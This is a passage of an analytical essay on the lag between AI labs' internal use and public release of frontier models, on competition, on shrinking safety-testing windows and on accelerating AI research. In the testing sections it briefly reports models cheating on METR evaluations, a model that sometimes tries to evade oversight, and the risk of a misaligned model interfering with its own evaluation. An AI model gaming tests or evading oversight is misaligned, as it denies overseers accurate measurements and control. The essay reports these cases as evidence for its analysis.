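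OpenAI's staff also got access to Astra in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that the model had to pass before internal use, then a period of restricted deployment, then wider access to Astra as a coding agent. Even someone with OpenAI's internal records would have to decide which of these steps to count from when measuring how long the lab held the model before release.

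### Why estimates disagree

OpenAI's wait before releasing o1 ranges from zero days to about ten months, depending on the starting date. The release came 295 days after the first press report about Q*. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, received the smaller o1-mini on 28 August 2024, 15 days before release, and o1-preview on 3 September, nine days before. Counting from the official announcement gives zero, because OpenAI released the model the same day.

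The count also depends on which release counts as the endpoint. OpenAI replaced the preview with the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, and using that date adds another 84 days. None of these figures is the release lag, because the date when OpenAI first used o1 internally is unknown.

For recent models, the easiest starting date to find is often the day outside testers got access. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used Claude to collect these dates from public reports and then spot-checked the results. The table compares some of these dates with the models' launch dates. The GPT-5.5 launch date comes from a blog post, *The OpenAI Trajectory*.

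| Model | First known outside access | Launch | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | about 2.5 months |
| o1 | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
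| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 days |

These intervals are minimums because a lab must have a working model before it can lend it to testers, and may have had it for months, as the history of o1 suggests. A short interval can mean that the lab invited testers late. Many developers publish no testing dates, so these models may not be typical.

Labs also keep changing a model while they prepare to release it. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview in February but ran most of its published tests on the final one. The 42 days to limited release therefore include work on the model as well as waiting. Counting from February is appropriate for studying what staff knew, but it overstates how long the finished model sat unused.

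A lab may have begun work on a model's successor before the model reaches the public. On 28 August, six days before Astra's limited release, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of the model. *The OpenAI Trajectory* dates the start of internal testing for GPT-5.6 to 30 April 2026, one week after GPT-5.5 came out. The post is not an official record, so it is weak evidence on its own.

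A model can be released on different dates in different countries, so the time a lab held it before release can depend on the country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Some of these models reached Europe later than other places, and some never arrived.

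Secrecy is the hardest problem in estimating how long labs hold models, because it hides the longest delays. A model that a lab never releases has no release lag, so averages leave it out and understate the typical wait. Google DeepMind published papers about its Chinchilla and Gato models in 2022 but never released either one. Labs may also have unreleased models that outsiders don't know about.

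### The Riemann proof

Labs sometimes reveal an unreleased model by publishing work done with it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the help of an unreleased version of Claude, which *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) describes as a "research" version. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only 11 days earlier.

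A proof is unusually good evidence of what an unreleased model can do, because people can check it without access to the model. Alpöge published this one in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and the community that maintains the language certified it the next day.

The proof also means that the model's first internal deployment was no later than 20 November. Alpöge must have been using this Claude before then, since the proof took time to find and write. When he or anyone else at Anthropic first got it is unknown, as is the date pretraining ended. By 5 December, 15 days after the proof, Anthropic had not released the model to the public.

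The proof is a poor measure of the capability gap. Alpöge, an expert, guided the approach for much of the work, although he says Claude far outpaced him towards the end. To learn how much the unreleased model contributed, someone with similar skills would have to make a similar effort with Fable 5.2. The unreleased model could also be far ahead in mathematics but only slightly better at other work.

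Mills reports a wider gap, citing people familiar with debates inside the labs. They say Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article also mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. The report deserves weight because it draws on more than two dozen sources, but readers cannot test its comparison of unreleased and public models. The proof is firmer evidence because readers can check it, though it covers only one model in one field.

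Outsiders can't rely on results like this to find hidden models, because the lab decides whether and when to publish a result and whether to admit that an unreleased model helped. A lab can also show off a mathematical proof more easily than an improvement to its training code, which it would probably want to keep secret.

### Are the waits getting shorter?

Labs may be holding models they mean to sell for less time than they used to. GPT-4 came out about seven months after its pretraining ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out two to five months after some point in its training, if Amodei meant the June model, and Fable 5.1 came out at most about three months after its training ended. But these are only three models from two companies, and the waits are measured from different points in training.

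GPT-4 and Fable 5.1 may also be different kinds of release. GPT-4 was a newly pretrained model, while Fable 5.1 could be an update to Fable 5, and an update should take less time to finish and test. If updates now make up more of labs' releases, the average wait would fall even with no change in the wait for newly pretrained models.

Public estimates from September 2026 put the wait at two to six weeks for updates and one to three months for newly pretrained models. It is unclear who made these estimates, and they are best read as informal guesses. The table provides little evidence for or against them. Mythos Preview took six weeks to reach even its selected users, and we know only the maximum length of part of the process for Fable 5.1. Either case could fit the estimates, but that would not show that they are accurate for other models.

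AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that labs were increasingly withholding models well ahead of the public ones, and gave the olympiad model as an example. Mythos Preview and the Claude model behind the Riemann proof are later examples. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially since labs also had unreleased models in 2022. Labs may be withholding more of their strongest models, or they may just be telling the public about more of them.

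Both changes could be happening at once. A lab could release its commercial models after a few weeks while holding back a few stronger research models for much longer, or never releasing them. The average release lag would then fall even as the capability gap grew.

The evidence is too sparse to tell. GovAI could collect 375 releases because launch dates are public, but the table here covers only ten models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and gives an exact date of first internal deployment for only one. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that outsiders had little information about how labs deploy models internally, and the releases of 2026 have added little.

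## Does competition make labs release sooner?

Shlegeris thinks long head starts have become rare mainly because competition has grown. He doubts that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. There is good evidence that competition between labs has become closer, but much less evidence that this has shortened the release lag.

### What a lab loses by waiting

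Until a lab releases a finished model, the model earns nothing from customers, who may sign up with a rival instead. Meanwhile, the press covers other companies' launches, and investors may decide that the lab has fallen behind. If a rival releases an equally good model first, the lab can still sell its own, but it loses the publicity of being ahead.

Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes how a lab's standing can change within months. OpenAI looked unstoppable until autumn 2025. Google's Gemini models then outperformed OpenAI's, which helped Google's parent company, Alphabet, win customers and investors. By spring 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, after its coding tool went viral.

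Customers also leave individual models quickly. The investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that after five months a model keeps between high single digits and about 40% of its customers, while ordinary software companies keep roughly 90%. The comparison overstates the danger to a lab, because a customer who moves from one Claude model to the next is still Anthropic's customer.

A simple condition shows how these pressures affect a launch date. It is an illustration, and real labs may not decide this way. A lab releases a model now, rather than a month from now, if:

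*monthly gain from selling + expected loss from being overtaken > monthly gain from exclusive use + cost of launching*

The expected loss is the chance that a rival launches an equal model during the month, multiplied by what the lab would lose if that happened. Exclusive use is valuable because the model speeds up the lab's own research and rivals can't distil it. The cost of launching includes whatever the lab would save on extra chips and customer support by waiting a month.

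Suppose that Tarn, the invented lab from earlier, could earn $200 million a month by selling Tarn 5. If Tarn waits a month, there is a 30% chance that a rival will match the model, which would cost Tarn $400 million, so the expected loss from waiting is $120 million. Releasing now is therefore worth $320 million in sales and avoided losses. Launching now would cost $100 million, and Tarn would give up the $150 million a month it gains by keeping the model to itself, for a total of $250 million. Tarn releases the model. With no rival close behind, releasing would be worth only $200 million, and Tarn would wait.

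Competition can also make a lab want to keep a model. In a closer race, the lab gains more from faster research and loses more if rivals copy the model's abilities. Competition therefore shortens the wait only if it increases the incentive to release more than the incentive to keep the model. Some decisions don't depend on this tradeoff. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI called off the launch because the model had failed safety and alignment tests.

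### How often labs release models

OpenAI's median interval between frontier releases fell from 170.5 days in 2023 to 49 days in 2026, according to counts attributed to the investment firm ARK. Release dates collected by Epoch AI support the second figure, with a median of 49 days across three intervals. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex 56 days later, GPT-5.4 28 days after that, and GPT-5.5 after another 49 days.

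The 2026 median is based on only three numbers, so it can change easily. GPT-5.6 came out 77 days after GPT-5.5, and the limited release of GPT-6 Astra followed 56 days later. Including these two intervals raises the median to 56 days.

The 2023 figure is harder to check because Epoch AI's index leaves out models released before that year. But the figure exactly matches the average of two intervals: 104 days from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to that of GPT-4, and 237 days from GPT-4 to the announcement of GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023. If ARK calculated it this way, the figure depends on only two intervals. Using Epoch AI's date for GPT-4 Turbo, 25 January 2024, would raise the average to 210.5 days.

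Other counts also show that OpenAI's releases have become more frequent. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) found that OpenAI's average gap between major releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29 over the same periods. Across seven labs combined, the average gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to eight in 2026, but much of that drop came from more labs starting to release models.

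Segreto's list is incomplete. He writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026 and an update in July. The results also depend on which models count as major. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI's list shows no newer Pro model by 1 September 2026, more than six months later. If only Pro models count, Google slowed down. But in August it released Gemini 3.7 Flash, which has a higher score than 3.1 Pro though it belongs to a cheaper product line.

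Some of the speed-up comes from smaller updates. Labs used to save their improvements for an annual flagship, and Segreto points out that they can switch to frequent small releases only once. Tunguz found no rise in the rate of releases by major labs from November 2025 onwards. Large improvements, of at least three points in the best available score on Artificial Analysis' index, came about three and a half months apart.

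Faster progress could also lead a lab with no rivals to release more often, because it would have better models to sell. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for earlier kinds of model. Release counts alone can't separate this effect from competitive pressure.

### How long a model stays the best

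How long a model stays at the top of a ranking is a more direct measure of competition. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days. No later model has led for a third as long, and the median lead since then is about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the long lead may partly reflect how exceptional GPT-4 was at release, but agrees that competition has since become much fiercer.

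Two other estimates are slightly shorter. Tunguz puts the average at 41 days. Aigazine reports an average of about 35 days at number one on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

By these numbers, a new model takes the lead every few weeks, but it often comes from the same lab as the previous leader, so rivals overtake each other less often than that. The table groups the leading models on Epoch AI's index by lab, using the release dates and scores in Epoch's data from 1 September 2026.

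| Lab in first place | From | Until | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
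| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | still first on 1 September 2026 | 84 so far | Claude Fable 5 |

A new model took first place 12 times in this period. In seven of those cases OpenAI replaced its own model, so the lead passed to another lab only five times in almost two years, or roughly once every five months. By this measure, a leading lab has had about a 20% chance each month of losing first place to a rival, somewhat less than the 30% chance that a rival would match Tarn.

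Some of the leads were tiny. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Fable 5 when Epoch AI measured time at the top, but by September the recalculated scores put Fable 5 ahead. Both differences were well within the margin of error.

A lab can also lose customers without losing first place, because a rival only has to be about as good. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026, four companies were within 25 points of each other on Arena (formerly LMArena). Anthropic led with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would have preferred Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time.

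Users may see more changes of leader than an index shows. The software developer Simon Willison says the widely acknowledged best model changed four times in November 2025, each time to one from a different company. Claude Opus 4.5 was then considered the best model for a couple of months, although it never led Epoch AI's index. A lab deciding when to launch may care more about being seen as the leader than about its exact score.

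### Frequent releases of old models

How often a lab releases models does not show how long it held them before release. Suppose a lab gives its staff a new model every two months and releases each one four months later. Staff get models on 1 January, 1 March and 1 May. The public gets the January model on 1 May and the March model on 1 July. Outsiders see a launch every two months, but each model is four months old at launch, and staff are always two models ahead.

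If Tarn shortened the wait to one month, the public would soon get much newer models. But once the backlog had cleared, launches would still come every two months, so anyone counting them would see no lasting change.

OpenAI launched a model every few weeks in early 2025 while it held a stronger one, o3. Epoch AI's records show that OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. In between, the company released o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. The version of o3 it released in April may not have been the one it announced in December.

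To show that competition shortens the lag, researchers would need the dates of first internal deployment and public release for a series of models from the same lab. They could then check whether the lab held models for less time when a rival was close than when it was clearly ahead. They would have to compare updates and newly pretrained models separately. Internal launch plans would be better evidence, since they could show that a lab moved a release date forward after a rival's announcement.

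Hardly any of the evidence needed to answer this question is public. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before the release. METR chose that number before OpenAI had told it anything about the real one. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information that allowed a more confident judgment. At least one outside group has therefore seen some of the evidence, but cannot publish it.

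Labs sometimes launch models close together. Four companies released frontier models in eight days in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). They may have been hurrying to keep up with each other, but so many labs release models every month or two that some launches will occasionally cluster by chance. The US government also affected the date of one of these launches. At its request, OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for trusted partners on 26 June (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). The public got the model on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026).

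### Less time for safety testing

The most direct evidence that labs are hurrying comes from people who test their models. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and links the change to competition from Google, Meta and xAI.

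According to Windows Central, one person familiar with the testing of o3 blamed commercial pressure: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". The person also said testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

The report relied on anonymous sources, and at least one tester had more time. METR spent three weeks evaluating o3 before its release, according to The Decoder. The six months for GPT-4 may also be an unusually long period to compare against, because GPT-4 was a much bigger step than most later releases.

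But short tests were common at the time, and not only at OpenAI. METR got an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave external evaluators one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In a week, evaluators can use basic methods to find obvious weaknesses. But with three weeks or less, they usually can't design new tests, build the software that lets a model attempt long tasks, or repeat tests that failed. Giving them longer can delay a release. It can also mean they test an early version that differs from the one customers get.

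The evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows what can go wrong when evaluators have little time. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and what became the final version on 7 November. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected the final version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. Two days later, it sent OpenAI a preliminary report. METR still concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because other benchmark results supported that conclusion. If the model had done something surprising, METR would have had little time to investigate.

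Later evidence is mixed. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access for GPT-5 than it usually does, which made a more meaningful evaluation possible. But when Anthropic was preparing Claude Opus 4.6 for release in February 2026, it was so short of time that it used the model itself to debug the software for testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with its own evaluation, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reproduces from a commentator's post.

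Outside testers had three to four weeks with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5, which is longer than the windows of less than a week reported in 2025 but much less than six months. Safety worries have since pushed labs to slow down as well. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in how labs think about scaling safely.

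Evaluators can get more access and still not reach a clear answer. METR (2026) tested both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family, and a version without safeguards. METR could also read the model's unedited reasoning. But the model cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure the length of tasks the model could complete. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

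METR nonetheless published its findings on 26 June, so the public could read an independent assessment of the model 13 days before they could use it. When a lab hurries a release, people may get the model sooner but know less about its dangers.

If a lab cuts the wait before release from four months to one by skipping tests, the access gap closes three months earlier, but nobody inside or outside the lab has the results of the skipped tests. The public may seem to have caught up with the lab's staff only because the staff know less than they would have after testing.

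Outsiders can find some dangers after release, and thousands of users will try things a small test team wouldn't think of. But outsiders usually can't use a version without safeguards, read the model's full reasoning or see the lab's records of how the model misbehaved during internal use. People with bad intentions also have the same model while outsiders are still looking for problems.

A fast launch can still include frank warnings. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it claimed to have overtaken Anthropic and disclosed in the same announcement that the model sometimes tries to evade oversight (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*). But a lab can only warn about problems it has found, so time for testing matters even at a lab that is open about problems.

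### Applications instead of models

Outsiders may learn less than before from a new model, even one that is thoroughly tested and released the day it is ready, because labs increasingly sell finished applications. Shlegeris's examples are OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, agents that use a web browser, and Deep Research, a tool that searches for information and writes a report. Users of these products may not know what the underlying model is doing. Shlegeris thinks labs have a financial reason to shift further toward applications, which earn higher margins than access to the model alone.

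Competition strengthens that reason. A rival can quickly match a model's test scores, but customers may stay with a tool that fits their work, and a coding tool helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI in business revenue. So the competition that makes a lab release a model sooner can also lead it to hide more of the model inside a product.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing between faster and more powerful versions depending on the question (Valentine, 2026, *The state of frontier AI models, 2026*). Most users saw a single product, so someone who got a poor answer could not easily tell whether the best version had failed or ChatGPT had chosen a weaker one. Developers who paid for direct access could still choose a particular version.

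An application can also make a model look weaker than it is. In METR's own testing software, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 40 minutes. When METR ran the model with the software behind Codex, the estimated task length fell to less than an hour. The two sets of tasks were not identical, and METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for somewhat different work. Still, an evaluator who could use the model only through Codex might have badly underestimated it.

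Direct access to a model lets outsiders change the instructions, add their own tools and repeat a test under the same conditions. If labs stopped offering it, outsiders would struggle to learn what the model itself can do, even if the release lag fell to zero.

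## Why does the same delay matter more when AI progress speeds up?

Even if competition never shortened the release lag, the lag could matter more in some years than in others. A lab that holds every model for three months keeps the public three months behind, but models improve more in those three months when progress is faster.

Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every *d* months and that outsiders are *L* months behind. The measure doubles *L/d* times during the lag, so if the best internal model has ability *A*, the best public one has *A* divided by 2^(L/d). Insiders are therefore ahead by a factor of:

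*2^(L/d)*

The level of ability cancels out, so the advantage depends only on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time. The table gives the advantage for a three-month lag. The last column shows how short the lag would have to be to keep the advantage at 1.35.

| Doubling time | Insiders' advantage with a three-month lag | Lag that keeps the advantage at 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.35 | 3 months |
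| 4 months | 1.7 | 52 days |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 26 days |
| 1 month | 8 | 13 days |

To keep the advantage constant, a lab must shorten the lag in proportion to the doubling time. Some pre-release work is hard to shorten that much. Measuring one model's ability on long tasks typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so this evaluation alone could take the whole 13 days.

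The formula describes an average, because real models arrive in jumps.

### How fast ability doubles

The best-known doubling times come from METR's "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to task length. A model with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for eight hours, since models usually finish much faster than people.

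In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the estimates with a larger set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time on the old 170 tasks | Doubling time on the new 228 tasks | Advantage from a three-month lag, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.4 |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.6 |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.0 |

Growth has been faster in recent years on both sets of tasks, but how much faster depends on the set. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. In August 2025, Greenblatt had put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

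*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, put growth at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of labs' spending on computing power.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more. In November it published a new evaluation with much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

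The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The formula compares two models, so an error that makes every horizon too long by the same proportion cancels out. A bias would not cancel out if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger human testers. The doubling time itself could then be wrong, and the reanalysis could not test this.

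Revenue gives a rough check on whether models are also becoming more useful. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. At those rates, revenue doubles in about seven, five and four months. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth could speed up simply because Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

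### When the doubling time keeps falling

A three-month lag gives insiders a constant 1.7-fold advantage if ability keeps doubling every four months, but that advantage grows if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Suppose insiders are always three months ahead, and the first doubling takes four months, the second two months and the third one month. Insiders are then ahead by a factor of 1.7 at the end of month four, 2.4 at the end of month six and 4 at the end of month seven.

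AI could produce this kind of growth by speeding up the research that improves it. Research uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up research, especially research on AI itself. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, used projections from the AI Futures Model to show how a fixed lag would affect this uplift. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members include Lifland and Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. The last two columns divide the insiders' uplift by the outsiders'.

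| Date | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift, 3 months behind | Outsiders' uplift, 6 months behind | Insider advantage, 3 months | Insider advantage, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2? | 1.5? | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 | 189 |

The question marks are in the original. Each row corresponds to a milestone in the model: an automated coder, then AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, then superintelligence. Insiders' uplift rises from 3.3 in August 2028 to 9 in November, 84 in February and 1,700 in May. It doubles about every two months at first, then every four weeks, then every three weeks. With a three-month lag, insiders' advantage grows from modest to twentyfold in less than a year.

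These projections come from one model, and according to the post, they probably overstate the gap. The figures are for software research, while many outsiders work in fields where AI helps less. For example, a policy researcher who spends most of the week talking to officials would gain little from a model that writes code 84 times as fast.

The dates are also outdated. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that in 2027 AI will be so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forum table puts that milestone in February 2029.

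They changed their minds mainly because of new evidence that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. Because the model underestimated the speedup so badly over such a short period, its exact numbers for 2029 deserve little trust.

### Has AI research already sped up?

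METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main measurement of the speedup uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that pace, a three-month delay covers as much progress as 5.7 months used to.

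Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the baseline of 1 gives roughly 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

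The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the case for the 80%.

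Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That interpretation no longer fits once Anthropic's internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's staff could therefore see the acceleration before outsiders had the data to show it.

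Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He has commercial reasons to make Anthropic's models sound powerful, but he was using the claim to argue for slowing down.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

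1. Models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If each had contributed half of past progress, for example, methods would have to improve three times as fast. After allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast.
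3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten.

A tenfold uplift for researchers can therefore only double progress, so an uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures the uplift for researchers or for progress. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report or see the redacted parts.

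Anthropic's employees informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, close to Cotra's ten, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic also reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

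The evidence makes it likely that research at Anthropic has sped up and that AI is a large part of the reason. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, and METR's study covers only one company.

### What could limit the effect

Limited computing power could stop faster AI progress from speeding up further progress. If labs have ten times as much research labour but the same number of chips, researchers may have to wait to test good ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence from Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this objection, because progress roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in compute. He still thinks chips could plausibly become a bottleneck later. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would need bigger training runs to discover them.

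In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Patel and Greenblatt (2026) debate how much automating AI research could speed up progress. Greenblatt's median guess is that it would produce four or five years of progress in one year. He argues that much of the research is easy to check, because a model can train a small network and see whether it learned faster. Patel suspects that progress depends heavily on data from human experts as well as on compute. He also doubts that training on small, checkable tasks would teach a model to come up with something like scaling laws, which took a new way of thinking about the problem.

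METR's November evaluation somewhat supports that doubt. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An insider whose model can do coding tasks twice as long may therefore have no advantage in choosing a research direction.

As a measure of usefulness, the time horizon has a similar weakness. METR's older tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. Most jobs are messier, and models do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Even within software, doubling the time horizon from four hours to eight helps someone whose projects take a day, but not someone whose projects take an hour.

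### Foresight in a faster year

If AI ability doubles every seven months, someone with two months of foresight can see a model 1.2 times as capable as today's best. If it doubles every four months, that model is 1.4 times as capable, and if it doubles every two months, it is twice as capable. If inside information is worth 2.5 months of foresight, as Shlegeris estimates, insiders can foresee a larger gain in ability when progress is faster.

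Cotra's own forecast shows how much difference a short delay can make. On 14 January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks, at about five hours. She predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

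With two months of foresight, she would have seen this result before making her forecast. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown only from five hours to about six in those two months, giving her little reason to change the forecast. Anthropic's staff probably had some version of Opus 4.6 on the day she made the forecast, since outside testers got one ten days later. The 12-hour figure is imprecise, though, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

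Outsiders can partly make up for the delay by extrapolating. If they know the doubling time and the lag, they can estimate how good the hidden models are. This works while the doubling time is steady but fails when the pace changes, because the first models to show the change are the ones outsiders can't see.

Faster progress also makes inside knowledge of capabilities become outdated sooner. At 1.9 times the old pace, a former employee's knowledge of a lab's best model is as outdated after six months as it once would have been after about eleven.

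## Would a lab that pulled ahead keep its best models inside?

Buck Shlegeris expects competition to keep shrinking insiders' head start for now, but he thinks the trend could reverse if one company pulled ahead because its models were speeding up its research. A company confident of its lead would have less need to sell its best model. It could keep that model for research and sell customers something else.

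The reasoning has four steps:

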